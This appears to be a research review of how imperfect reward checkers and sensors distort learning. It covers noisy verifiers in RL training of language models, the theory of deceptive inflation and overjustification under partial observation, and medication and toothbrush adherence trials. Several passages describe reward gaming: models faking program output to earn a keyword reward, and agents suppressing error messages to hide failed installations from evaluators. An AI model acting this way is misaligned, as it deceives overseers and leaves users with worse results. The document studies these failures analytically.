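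The training budget explains some of the disagreement. A learner that needs twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy will finish behind if training stops on schedule, even if it would get there with more training. The OLMo results in the table above fit this explanation. Egashira and colleagues class random misses as a delay, yet OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the checker missed half of its correct answers. When they repeated the main experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model for only 250 steps, the delayed runs finished further behind, which they attribute to the shorter training. They didn't extend the 500-step runs to see whether OLMo would catch up.

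Other losses would remain no matter how long training lasted. Many training methods include a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting behavior. It applies even when every attempt in a group scores 0, so such a group can still pull the model back toward that behavior.

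In the simplest version, the model maximizes its average reward minus *β* times the divergence. Training then settles where the odds of a correct answer are

starting odds × e<sup>*s*/*β*</sup>

if the checker randomly misses a share 1 − *s* of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. For a model that starts at 20% accuracy, with *β* set to an illustrative 0.2, the final accuracy is 97% with a perfect checker and 75% with one that misses half of the correct answers. More steps won't close this gap, because the weaker reward now balances the penalty at a lower accuracy.

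El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar result for GRPO itself. With a fixed KL penalty and random reward errors, the model still improves on its starting point but settles at a strictly lower accuracy than with correct rewards. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues, who left the penalty out of their experiments and whose equations show that adding one makes the final accuracy depend on *J*.

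The same penalty can preserve some of the behavior that a blind spot discourages. In the two-route example, a learner that started with an even split and had a *β* of 0.2 would still use route B 41% of the time after training, compared with 73% if the sensor were perfect. A strong penalty thus makes random misses more harmful but keeps a blind spot from eliminating a route.

The loss varies widely between models. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models with a checker that rejected 20% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones. On competition math problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored less than 2 points lower than it did with correct rewards, while Qwen3-4B scored almost 13 points lower. Part of the loss may come from the training setup, which lacked the usual limit on how far one update can change a response's probability. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring the limit in a short test raised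 accuracy under faulty rewards by about 6 points.

Of two existing reward models, the one with the higher *J* unexpectedly gave worse training results. AceMath-7B-RM, which had many misses and few false positives, has a *J* of 0.59. The other, based on Llama 3.1, rejected 32% of correct answers and accepted 22% of wrong ones, for a *J* of 0.46. Yet Llama-3.2-1B reached only 52.5% with AceMath, compared with 64.0% with the Llama-based reward model, and a small Qwen model also did slightly better with the Llama-based one. One possible explanation is that AceMath's misses were concentrated on particular kinds of answers. Another is that the estimated error rates were misleading, since El Mansouri and colleagues created the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones, and a model's own mistakes may look different.

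For a blind spot, the outcome depends most on whether the learner has another route that registers. If that route works just as well, as in the arithmetic experiments, accuracy can recover. If it works less well, accuracy settles at that route's level, and further training only makes the learner more likely to use it. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in a domain, training on that domain can at best plateau, because no correct answer earns a reward.

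The learner also has to find the other route, and training on rewards can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. Rad and colleagues show that an approach that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and in practice a very rare one may not appear before training ends. Qwen could switch to Chinese because it already had some chance of answering in Chinese. A model that knew only English and had no way to fool the detector would have received no reward, however good its arithmetic was.

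### How false positives differ

If a checker never accepts wrong answers, the average reward can't be higher than the true success rate. Rejecting correct answers can make a learner give up a better route, but it can't give the learner a high reward for bad work. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, the average reward can exceed the true success rate.

Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that accepted any response containing a chosen word, right or wrong. With the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin their answers that way while continuing to do the arithmetic. Nearly every attempt then scored 1, so the advantages fell to 0, and accuracy stalled at 64.3% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo. With "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6% for Qwen and 2.0% for OLMo.

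Training makes wrongful rejections rarer because the learner produces less of the valid behavior that the checker rejects. Wrongful acceptances become more common because they are rewarded, so an error that is rare at first can come to dominate training. The harm depends on what else the model does when it produces the rewarded pattern. "Certainly" tended to come with ordinary worked solutions, while "python" came with invented results.

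A checker can have both faults, and they can interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly" and gave the rule against English priority. Qwen again switched to Chinese, which kept it from using "Certainly", and its gains in accuracy were only delayed. OLMo, trained with the same checker, collapsed completely.

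## Paying a cost to make good work visible

A learner whose good work doesn't register can switch to another way of working, as the models in the arithmetic experiments did, or keep doing the same work and give up something to make it visible. For example, a patient who usually carries the evening dose in a pocket could go home early every night to open the monitored bottle. This would improve the record but not the treatment, and the patient would lose part of every evening.

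Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this behavior mathematically in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses or recorded attempts at a task, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The AI system then trains to score well with the reward model. The human evaluators are part of the sensor, and they often see only some of what happened. Someone who asks a chatbot to search the web sees the answer but not the pages the chatbot read, and may still rate the answer thumbs up or thumbs down.

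### What the evaluator sees and believes

Let *s* stand for everything that happened during one attempt at a task. The *observation function*, *O*, turns this into what the evaluator sees, *o* = *O*(*s*). Different attempts can produce the same observation. An empty log, for example, might mean that everything went well or that the agent did nothing. The evaluator's *belief*, *B*(*s*′ | *o*), is the probability they give to *s*′ having happened when they see *o*.

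The true value of an attempt is its return, *G*(*s*). The evaluator can only credit it with the average return of the attempts they think might lie behind the observation:

*G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) = sum over all *s*′ of *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′)

Suppose an agent can do a job silently, which is worth 10 to the user, or do it and keep a log, which is worth 8 because writing the log takes time. Doing nothing is worth 0 and also leaves no log. An evaluator who sees no log and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent did the job credits it with 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A log removes the doubt, so the evaluator credits logged work with 8. An agent trained on these judgments will keep logs, and the user will get 2 less from every job than silent work would give.

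Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators usually prefer the attempt they credit with more, but not always. If the credited returns differ by *d*, the evaluator chooses the higher one with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*βd*</sup>)

where *β* measures how consistent the evaluator is. With *β* = 1, they would prefer logged work to silent work about 95% of the time. Given enough choices, a learning system can work back from such percentages to the size of each difference.

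Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so it treats the credited return as the true return. Let *J* be a policy's average true return and *J*<sub>obs</sub> its average credited return. Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, standard RLHF favors the policy with the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub>.

### Overjustification and deceptive inflation

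The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. For each attempt, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

*E*⁺(*s*) = max(0, *G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*) − *G*(*s*))

*E*⁻(*s*) = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *G*<sub>obs</sub>(*s*))

Silent work in the example has an underestimation error of 5. Averaging these errors over everything a policy *π* does gives *E*⁺(*π*) and *E*⁻(*π*), which the researchers use to compare the policy with a reference policy, *π*<sub>ref</sub>:

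| Behavior | Change in error | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive inflation** | *E*⁺(*π*) > *E*⁺(*π*<sub>ref</sub>) | *J*<sub>obs</sub>(*π*) > *J*<sub>obs</sub>(*π*<sub>ref</sub>) |
| **Overjustification** | *E*⁻(*π*) < *E*⁻(*π*<sub>ref</sub>) | *J*(*π*) < *J*(*π*<sub>ref</sub>) |

A policy overjustifies relative to another if it has both a lower underestimation error and a lower true return. The agent that keeps logs overjustifies relative to one that works silently, because logging reduces the underestimation error from 5 to 0 and the true return from 10 to 8.

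Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 for planning. A student who spends the whole hour on the report leaves the advisor better informed but gets no help with the next steps.

Their main theorem compares a truly optimal policy with one that is optimal under standard RLHF. If observations contain no randomness and neither policy is optimal by the other's measure, then relative to the truly optimal policy, the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

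The proof is short. For any attempt, *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ equals the credited return minus the true return, so for any policy

*E*⁺(*π*) − *E*⁻(*π*) = *J*<sub>obs</sub>(*π*) − *J*(*π*)

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the RLHF policy raises *J*<sub>obs</sub> and lowers *J*, so the right side rises. The left side must rise too, so either overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down, or both. The changes in *J*<sub>obs</sub> and *J* satisfy the other condition of each definition. In the silence example, the right side rises by 5, from −5 to 0, because *J*<sub>obs</sub> rises by 3 and *J* falls by 2.

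Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as a bound in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look best only if evaluation errors shift in its favor by at least as much as its true return falls. They call this shift a deceptive advantage, but the bound also applies to an agent that honestly corrects an underestimate, such as the one that keeps logs.

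An agent can meet either definition without intending anything. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, told Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that the researchers deliberately avoided claims about what goes on inside the agent, which can learn either behavior by trial and error. Emmons compared overjustification to a child who is supposed to be cleaning the house but keeps carrying a broom through the living room so that the parents will notice, which slows the cleaning and interrupts the parents' television.

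Filan saw a resemblance to costly signaling in economics, in which people give something up to prove a quality that others can't see directly. Emmons thought the main difference was that in economics the sender bears the loss, whereas an overjustifying agent gains credit at the human's expense. In the silence example, the agent's score rises from 5 to 8 while the user loses 2.

### What happens when the evaluator trusts silence

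One apparent remedy is to trust the agent more. If the evaluator believes with probability *b* that silence means success, they credit silent work with 10*b*, which exceeds 8 when *b* is above 0.8. (In the 99DOTS study, silence went with a recently taken dose 78% of the time, so even an evaluator with accurate beliefs might fall short of such a threshold.)

But an agent that does nothing gets the same credit as one that works silently, which is 9 at a belief of 90%. The agent therefore has no reason to do the job, and it has a reason to stay idle if trying could produce a visible failure.

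Lang and colleagues show this with an agent that installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A quiet installation produces a message only if it fails. A verbose one also produces a long log when it succeeds, which the user dislikes. Suppose that a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4, a failure −1 and skipping NumPy 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Their formulas then give these average returns for the NumPy step:

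| Choice | True return | Credited, if evaluator thinks silence means success 10% of the time | Credited, if evaluator thinks silence means success 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Install quietly** | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| **Install with a verbose log** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Skip NumPy** | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The doubtful evaluator gets verbose logs, a loss of 0.5, while the trusting evaluator gets no NumPy, a loss of 2. As in the simpler example, quiet installation earns more credit than verbose installation once the evaluator's belief passes 80%, but skipping overtakes verbose installation at 30%. Quiet installation is never the agent's best choice at any level of trust, because skipping leaves the same log as a quiet success without the risk of an error message.

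The researchers also construct a case in which no way of choosing between observations would help. The best action occasionally fails visibly but otherwise looks the same as a slightly worse one, so an agent trained on appearances always prefers a worse action.

The NumPy example also shows that the formal definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests. Skipping NumPy in front of the trusting evaluator is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the return by 4.5. In the researchers' results, it also counts as overjustification, because it removes quiet installation's small underestimation error of 0.25 and lowers the true return, even though the agent has shown the evaluator nothing.

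Trusting silence can also reward an agent for hiding failure. In another of the paper's examples, the agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5 and not trying 0. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, which makes a failed installation look as if the agent never tried. Suppose the user values a hidden failure at −6, slightly worse than a visible one. An evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance that silence hides a failure gives silence a score of −3. That is better than the −5 for a visible failure, so the agent learns to suppress errors.

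An evaluator must be very suspicious to prevent this. One who is 80% sure that silence hides a failure still scores the silence at −4.8. An honest error message earns more only if the evaluator is more than about 83% (5/6) sure.

Strong suspicion can push an agent to act when it should do nothing. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent shouldn't try to install it. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure scores the decision not to try at −5.4. An open attempt returns −3.5 on average, so the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification, and it lowers the user's average return by 3.5 compared with not trying.

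### Recovering the true return

A designer who knows the evaluator's belief can take it into account. If the evaluator gives silence a value of 5, thinks silence means success half the time, and values idleness at 0, then silent success must be worth 5/0.5 = 10. More generally, the learning system looks for a return function that would lead someone with this belief to make the observed choices.

More than one return function may fit the evaluator's choices. Two functions lead to identical choices if their averages under the evaluator's belief differ by the same constant, possibly zero, for every observation. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues call the remaining differences the *ambiguity*, written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. The set im **Γ** contains every return function that comes from adding up rewards for individual states, and ker **B** contains every function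 that averages to zero under the belief for each observation. If the only function in both sets is zero, perfect data on the evaluator's choices determines the true return up to a constant.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The evaluator can't distinguish a quiet success from skipping NumPy, but they can read the other logs clearly. They value Python followed by a failed NumPy installation at 0, and a failed NumPy installation without Python at −1, so Python alone must be worth 1. If the doubtful evaluator credits the unclear log with 1.5, the system can solve

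0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *x* = 1.5

which gives *x* = 6, or 1 for Python and 5 for NumPy.

In the CUDA example, the reward function remains ambiguous even when the designer knows the evaluator's belief exactly. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and no other log separates the two cases, so the designer can infer only their average value from the evaluator's choices. A learned reward function could fit every choice while giving a huge reward for success with suppressed errors and a correspondingly low one for ordinary success. An agent trained on this function would learn to suppress errors.

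Lang and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated evaluator. They fitted reward functions to its choice probabilities for 28 pairs of attempts and then calculated the best policy for each function. Ten runs of each setup gave the same policy every time:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about silence | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CUDA, 50%** | 50% hidden failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
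| **CUDA, 10%** | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Doesn't try (optimal) |
| **NumPy, 50%** | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly (optimal) |
| **NumPy, 50%** | 10% quiet success | Installs with a verbose log | Installs quietly (optimal) |

Modeling the belief gave the optimal policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF never did. The researchers attribute the success in the CUDA case to luck, because ambiguity remains there too. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works in very small environments when the designer knows the belief exactly, but they don't show how well anyone could model a real person.

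Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the designer's estimate of the evaluator's belief causes only a limited error in the inferred return, though that limit can be loose. If the designer in the silence example thought the evaluator's belief was 40% when it was really 50%, the inferred value of silent work would be 5/0.4 = 12.5 instead of 10. The same 10-point mistake would distort the value more if the true belief were lower.

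A larger obstacle is that people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead model which features an evaluator thinks are present. They discuss an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that modeled their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

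In this version, an attempt's return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. The credited return is the same sum, but it uses the features the evaluator believes are present. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity, which is the case if the true features of every possible attempt can be written as a weighted combination of the features the evaluator perceives across different observations. If an evaluator always assumes that finished work is also tidy, even though some of it isn't, their feedback can't be used to work out how much they value each quality separately. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to build belief models, but the proposal is preliminary and they report no experiments.

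Evaluators can also misjudge what an agent is able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) bounds how much such mistakes can affect the trained policy's return, in a simplified setting with noiseless preferences.

### How much visibility is worth

Filan objected that overjustification, in which an agent sacrifices some performance to keep people informed, "kind of seems good" if they are worried about what the agent might do wrong or want to design a better one. A log can help someone find a fault, settle a dispute or decide whether to give the agent a more important job. The silence example leaves out these benefits and treats the log only as lowering the value of the work.

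The definition can accommodate the objection. Overjustification requires a fall in the true return, which should include any value the designer places on the record. If the log itself is worth *v*, logged work is worth 8 + *v*, and the agent is right to keep logs whenever *v* is more than 2. In some jobs, such as the bank's identity checks mentioned earlier, the record may be required.

A designer can estimate *v* from what people would do with the record:

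*v* = share of jobs with a fault that only the log would reveal × chance that someone finds it × loss avoided − cost of reading

Suppose that 5% of jobs have such a fault, a reader would catch half of these faults, and each catch avoids a loss of 100. Reading the logs then saves an average of 2.5 per job. If reading costs an average of 0.2 per job, *v* is 2.3, slightly more than the cost of writing the log. Unread logs avoid no losses this way, though they might still deter misconduct or be useful in a later investigation.

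Without a correction, the evaluator's doubt determines how much real value the agent will give up to produce a log, whatever the log is worth. At a belief of 50%, the agent gets 5 for silent work, so it will give up as much as 5 to produce a log. If the log is worth only 2.3, the agent gives up too much whenever producing it takes between 2.3 and 5. At a belief of 90%, assuming it still does the job, the agent will give up no more than 1, so it will skip some logs that are worth producing. The designer has to correct the credit for silent work as well as add a bonus of 2.3 for the log, because with the bonus alone, the agent would give up as much as 7.3 at a belief of 50%.

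How much the agent loses by making its work visible also depends on what it would do otherwise. In the NumPy example, verbose logging earns 0.5 less reward than quiet installation, but standard RLHF never selects quiet installation. The realistic alternative is skipping NumPy, and verbose logging earns 1.5 more than that. The theorem uses the truly optimal policy as its reference, which helps describe what goes wrong but can make visibility look worse than it is. Emmons told Filan that the researchers had considered letting users choose the reference, but worried that a poor choice could badly distort the definition.

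Researchers have measured a similar tradeoff in math. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a way to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, and calls the resulting loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model scored about 60% on grade-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. A designer would have to decide whether easier checking was worth losing about 20 correct answers in every 100.

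Kim and Lee reduced this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a smaller model can check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee suggest this may be partly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

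They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They also measured the translator's faithfulness only by whether it kept the solver's final answer, so a translation could include steps the solver never took. Such a translation might be enough for a reader who wants to check the answer, but an auditor who needs to know how the solver reached it would still need the original solution.

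## Health programs that learn from adherence sensors

Some health programs use data from adherence devices to teach software when to contact patients and what to tell them. The software sends a message, checks the device's record of what the patient did next, and learns to favor messages that tend to be followed by recorded adherence. The software is now the learner, but the patient still decides whether to take the medicine and whether to use the device.

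### Two ways a message can raise the reward

Suppose a patient takes a share *q* of the prescribed doses, and an electronic pill bottle records a share *s* of those. If the patient never opens the bottle without taking a dose, the average reward is *s* × *q*. A message that changes these shares to *q*′ and *s*′ changes the reward by

*s*(*q*′ − *q*) + *q*′(*s*′ − *s*)

The first term comes from taking more medicine and the second from using the bottle more consistently. The software receives only the total, as in this invented example:

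| Message | Doses taken | Taken doses recorded | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 80% | 75% | 0.60 |
| **Why the drug matters** | 88% | 75% | 0.66 |
| **What the bottle recorded last week** | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |

The software learns to send the message about the bottle's record, so the patient doesn't take the extra doses that the other message would have prompted. The better record is somewhat useful to the clinic, but the program was meant to get people to take more medicine. Checking the bottle's accuracy beforehand wouldn't solve the problem, because the message changes it.

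### Choosing texts by pill-bottle openings

The REINFORCE trial, reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024), enrolled 60 patients in Boston with type 2 diabetes and an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over the past few months, and most guidelines aim for a lower level than these patients had. Each patient received an electronic bottle for each of their oral diabetes drugs. For six months, software sent a daily text to 29 of the patients, while the other 31 did not get these texts.

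The software chose from 128 texts. A text could stress the benefits of taking the medicine or the dangers of missing it. It could also include a mention of loved ones, a reflective question, a reminder, information, or the number of days the patient had taken the medicine in the past week. The software used a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks an action to suit the current situation and learns from the reward that follows, without planning further ahead.

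The daily reward ranged from 0 to 1:

*R* = average, over the patient's drugs, of (counted bottle openings / prescribed doses)

The software counted at most one opening in about three hours, so that reopening a bottle wouldn't be counted as another dose. A patient on one twice-daily drug who took out both doses in the morning and carried the evening one would therefore earn a reward of 0.5 for a day of perfect adherence.

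If a bottle seemed disconnected, the program withheld that day's reward to avoid learning from bad data. But if no value had arrived after two days, it entered a 0. A long connection failure could therefore count as missed medicine, and patients didn't get a text asking them to reconnect until seven days had passed.

The bottles recorded average adherence of 74.3% in the group that received texts and 67.7% in the control group, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for initial differences between the groups roughly doubled the gap to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

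These results come from the same bottles that supplied the reward. Suppose both groups took 80% of their doses, but the bottles recorded 85% of those doses in the control group and 93% in the intervention group. Recorded adherence would be 68% and 74%, close to the trial's raw averages, even though the texts had not increased the number of doses taken. Nothing in the trial suggests this happened, but the bottle data can't rule it out.

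Lauffenburger and colleagues gave both groups bottles so that any effect of being monitored would be similar in each. They also cite earlier research in which bottle records correlated strongly with pill-taking. But only one group received daily texts about medicine, which could have changed how those patients used the bottles.

The texts about the past week seem most likely to have done so. A patient who had taken some pills from a travel case would see that the count was too low and could correct it by using the bottle. Recorded adherence averaged 90.7% on days when patients received this feedback, compared with 76% to 81% for the other features listed. But the software chose who received each text, so patients who got feedback may already have had better records.

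The researchers also found that the five message features explained more of the daily variation in adherence as the trial went on, eventually over 40%. They take this as a sign that the software learned to send more effective messages. But the figure could have risen even if the texts affected only bottle use, because the trial measured adherence by recorded bottle openings.

### Timing prompts with a sensing toothbrush

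Oralytics, a program for people at risk of dental disease, uses an electric toothbrush with built-in sensors. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the program's first trial, in which 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles each took part for 70 days. The analysis covers 72 of them because an engineering fault spoiled the other seven patients' data. Twice a day, before the participant's usual brushing time, the software decided whether to send a prompt through a phone app. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, the planned messages offered gifts for the participant or a charity, feedback on past brushing, and educational information.

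Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the reward for each half-day:

*R* = *Q* − *C*, where *Q* = min(*B* − *P*, 180)

*B* is the number of seconds spent brushing and *P* the number of seconds spent pressing too hard. The limit of 180 keeps the software from encouraging people to brush for too long. *C* is 0 if the software sends no prompt. If it sends one,

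*C* = *ξ*₁ × [recent brushing above 111 and recent prompts above 50%] + *ξ*₂ × [recent prompts above 80%]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and "recent" means a weighted average over the past week. The deduction represents the risk that frequent prompts will annoy people or lose their effect, which a contextual bandit would otherwise ignore. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) initially planned to set both weights to 100. With those weights, if a good brusher who had received prompts 60% of the time got another one and then brushed well for 120 seconds, the software would receive a reward of only 20. In their simulations, people brushed worst when both weights were zero.

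The designers thus made the reward differ from brushing quality in order to improve that quality. But they treated *Q* as the true outcome, and *Q* also comes from a sensor. The toothbrush measures duration and pressure, which are closer to the desired behavior than opening a bottle is. But it can't detect brushing with an ordinary toothbrush, so someone who used one on a trip would presumably score 0.

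The scoring rule also leaves out some brushing, because it counts only the first session in each half-day window. Someone who brushed for 30 seconds after breakfast and two minutes after lunch would score at most 30 for that window.

Trella and colleagues considered rewarding people for brushing all parts of the mouth evenly, but left this out of the reward because the information was available for only about 82% of sessions in a pilot. The brush needed a Bluetooth connection, and the participant had to stand close enough to its dock. Including the measure could have penalized people for standing too far away. Without it, people can brush unevenly and still earn the full reward.

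The system excluded unavailable or malformed data from learning. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that the brushing data came from an outside system, so automatic checks looked for problems such as failed requests, wrong formats and empty fields. These checks cannot catch a correctly formatted zero for someone who brushed with a different toothbrush.

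Trella and colleagues report that *Q* was 0 in 47.7% of the half-day windows and averaged 131 seconds in the rest. They don't estimate how many zeros came from unrecorded brushing, and their simulation treats each zero as a window in which the participant didn't intend to brush.

To test whether the software had learned anything, the researchers compared its estimates in each of 16 situations with those from 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no effect in that situation. It had learned that prompts helped in the evening when someone had a poor brushing record, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that they didn't help in the morning when someone had a nearly ideal record, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A third pattern that looked like learning was probably due to chance. The researchers left the program's overall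 effect on brushing to a separate analysis.

A poor brushing record and an unopened app could mean that someone isn't brushing or is using another toothbrush. A prompt might get the first person to brush and the second to switch to the toothbrush with the sensor, and the software would receive a higher reward in both cases.

Unrecorded brushing could also lead to more prompts, because the deduction starts when prompts pass 50% for someone with a good record but only when they pass 80% for someone with a poor one. The software learned one model from all participants, so misleading records from a few could affect everyone's prompts. The Oralytics researchers don't report finding any of these possible harms.

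*SigmaScheduling* (2025) reuses the data to test a way to time prompts so that they arrive before people brush. It treats the brushing times the toothbrush recorded as "ground truth".

### Planning home visits from phone calls

Killian, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Prescribe Interventions for Tuberculosis Patients Using Digital Adherence Data*, studied about 17,000 patients in Mumbai who reported their doses through 99DOTS. Their software predicts which patients will stop reporting doses, so that health workers can visit them first. The researchers trained it on 99DOTS records, which raises a problem similar to that of a sensor-based reward, although they didn't use reinforcement learning and tested the software only on past data.

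The data contained 1.46 million doses reported by phone and 0.71 million entered by health workers. The software treated either kind of report as a dose taken and a day with neither as a dose missed. On the 99DOTS dashboard, a patient moves from "medium" to "high" attention after four or more missed doses in seven days. The training label was

*y* = 1 if a "medium" patient becomes "high" within the next week, and 0 otherwise

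At the same false-positive rate, the software identified 248 such patients in advance in the test data, compared with 204 for a rule that flagged anyone with three missed calls. The software could also have alerted health workers before 360 missed doses, compared with 204 for the rule.

The researchers then had the software plan a week of visits for a health worker who could go to one location a day. The plan maximizes

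sum over days *t* and locations *i* of *x*<sub>*it*</sub> × (sum of *c*<sub>*jt*</sub> over the patients *j* at location *i*)

Here *x*<sub>*it*</sub> is 1 if the worker visits location *i* on day *t*, and *c*<sub>*jt*</sub> is 1 if a visit that day would reach patient *j* on or before the first day they would have missed a dose. Training the software directly on this objective produced about 15% more successful visits than training it to predict *c* accurately.

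This objective still counts a day without a report as a "missed dose." So the software could send a health worker to someone who is about to stop calling but will keep taking the pills, while another patient who needs help waits. It can't learn which visits get people to call, because the objective measures whom the worker reaches in time, not what those patients do afterward. It could learn this if a health program kept retraining the software on the calls that followed each visit.

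Killian and colleagues found strong signs that some patients took their medicine without calling. Nearly 15% of patients with a known treatment outcome had called on fewer than a quarter of days, yet were cured or completed treatment. The researchers conclude that these patients took their medicine regularly but chose not to call. However, a good outcome doesn't prove that someone took every dose, and some patients may have been unable to call. The 15% is a share of all patients with a known outcome, so it doesn't show what share of the patients who rarely called had good outcomes.

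Missed calls in the first week were almost useless for identifying these patients. The number of doses that health workers entered by hand that week worked nearly as well as the machine-learning models. The patients were concentrated at certain treatment centers. The researchers suggest moving these patients to another monitoring method.

The call record still helped predict patients' health. Using data from the first 35 days, the software could identify 80% of the patients who later had a bad outcome, while wrongly flagging 42% of the others. Counting missed doses would have wrongly flagged 70%.

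### Separating device use from the behavior itself

To find out whether a message changes the behavior or only the use of the device, researchers need a second measure that doesn't depend on the device. They also need it both for people who receive the message and for people who don't, because the message may change how much the device misses. The three projects differ in what they had:

| | Drug level or other physical trace | Health outcome | Second record of the behavior |
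|---|---|---|---|
| **REINFORCE** | None reported | HbA1c collected, but effect not reported with the main result | Self-reports collected, but effect not reported with the main result |
| **Oralytics** | None in the analysis of learning | None in the analysis of learning | None in the analysis of learning |
| **Killian and colleagues** | None | Treatment outcome | Doses entered by health workers |

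HbA1c might not have answered the question for REINFORCE. The trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about one percentage point between the groups, and diet and other treatment also affect HbA1c. Testing for the drug itself during an unannounced visit, as researchers did with 99DOTS, would be more direct.

*Monetary incentives for improving smartphone-measured oral hygiene behaviors in young children* describes a small trial in Los Angeles that paid 36 families based on brushing recorded by a Bluetooth toothbrush. The researchers also tracked how often parents synced the brush with the app, and tried measuring plaque from photographs, which could provide a second measure of brushing. If payments increased syncing and recorded brushing but left plaque unchanged, the researchers would have reason to doubt that the children's teeth were any cleaner.

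*Effectiveness of a digital health intervention* reports a trial with 168 people who had diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group received texts chosen by reinforcement learning, and another received randomly chosen texts. Comparing these groups can show whether the learning added anything. But the main outcome was the number of steps counted by a phone app, which misses steps taken without the phone, so a message could raise the total just by getting someone to carry the phone.

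A planned successor to REINFORCE includes a similar comparison. The trial listing, Veeva's *Refinement and adaption of reinforcement learning to personalize behavioral messaging*, describes a control group that receives untailored texts up to once a day. If the reward again comes from pill bottles, the tailored texts could do better only because they are better at getting patients to use the bottles. The trial will also compare clinical outcomes, which could help show whether patients' health improved along with their recorded adherence.

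## Finding the valid work a sensor rejects

Valid work that a sensor rejects leaves the same record as real failure, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the record to find it.

### Why the reward log isn't enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a result of this kind for AI training. The proof assumes an unusually complete log, with every prompt, response and score, as well as the model's parameters and gradients. It compares two situations with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. Because training uses only the verifier's scores, runs that start from the same model and make the same random choices produce the same responses, scores and updates in both situations, so their logs are identical. An alarm based only on the log must therefore go off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

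The log doesn't show which accepted responses are wrong, even if we know that some are, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" on all the accepted responses would leave it unchanged. For the same reason, no change to training based on the log alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

These results concern wrongly accepted work. The proofs assume no wrong rejections, though an appendix explains that the limits remain without that assumption. The paper doesn't state a matching result for wrongly rejected work, but one follows from the same argument. The verifier gives the same scores whether all the rejected responses are wrong or some are right, so the logs are again identical.

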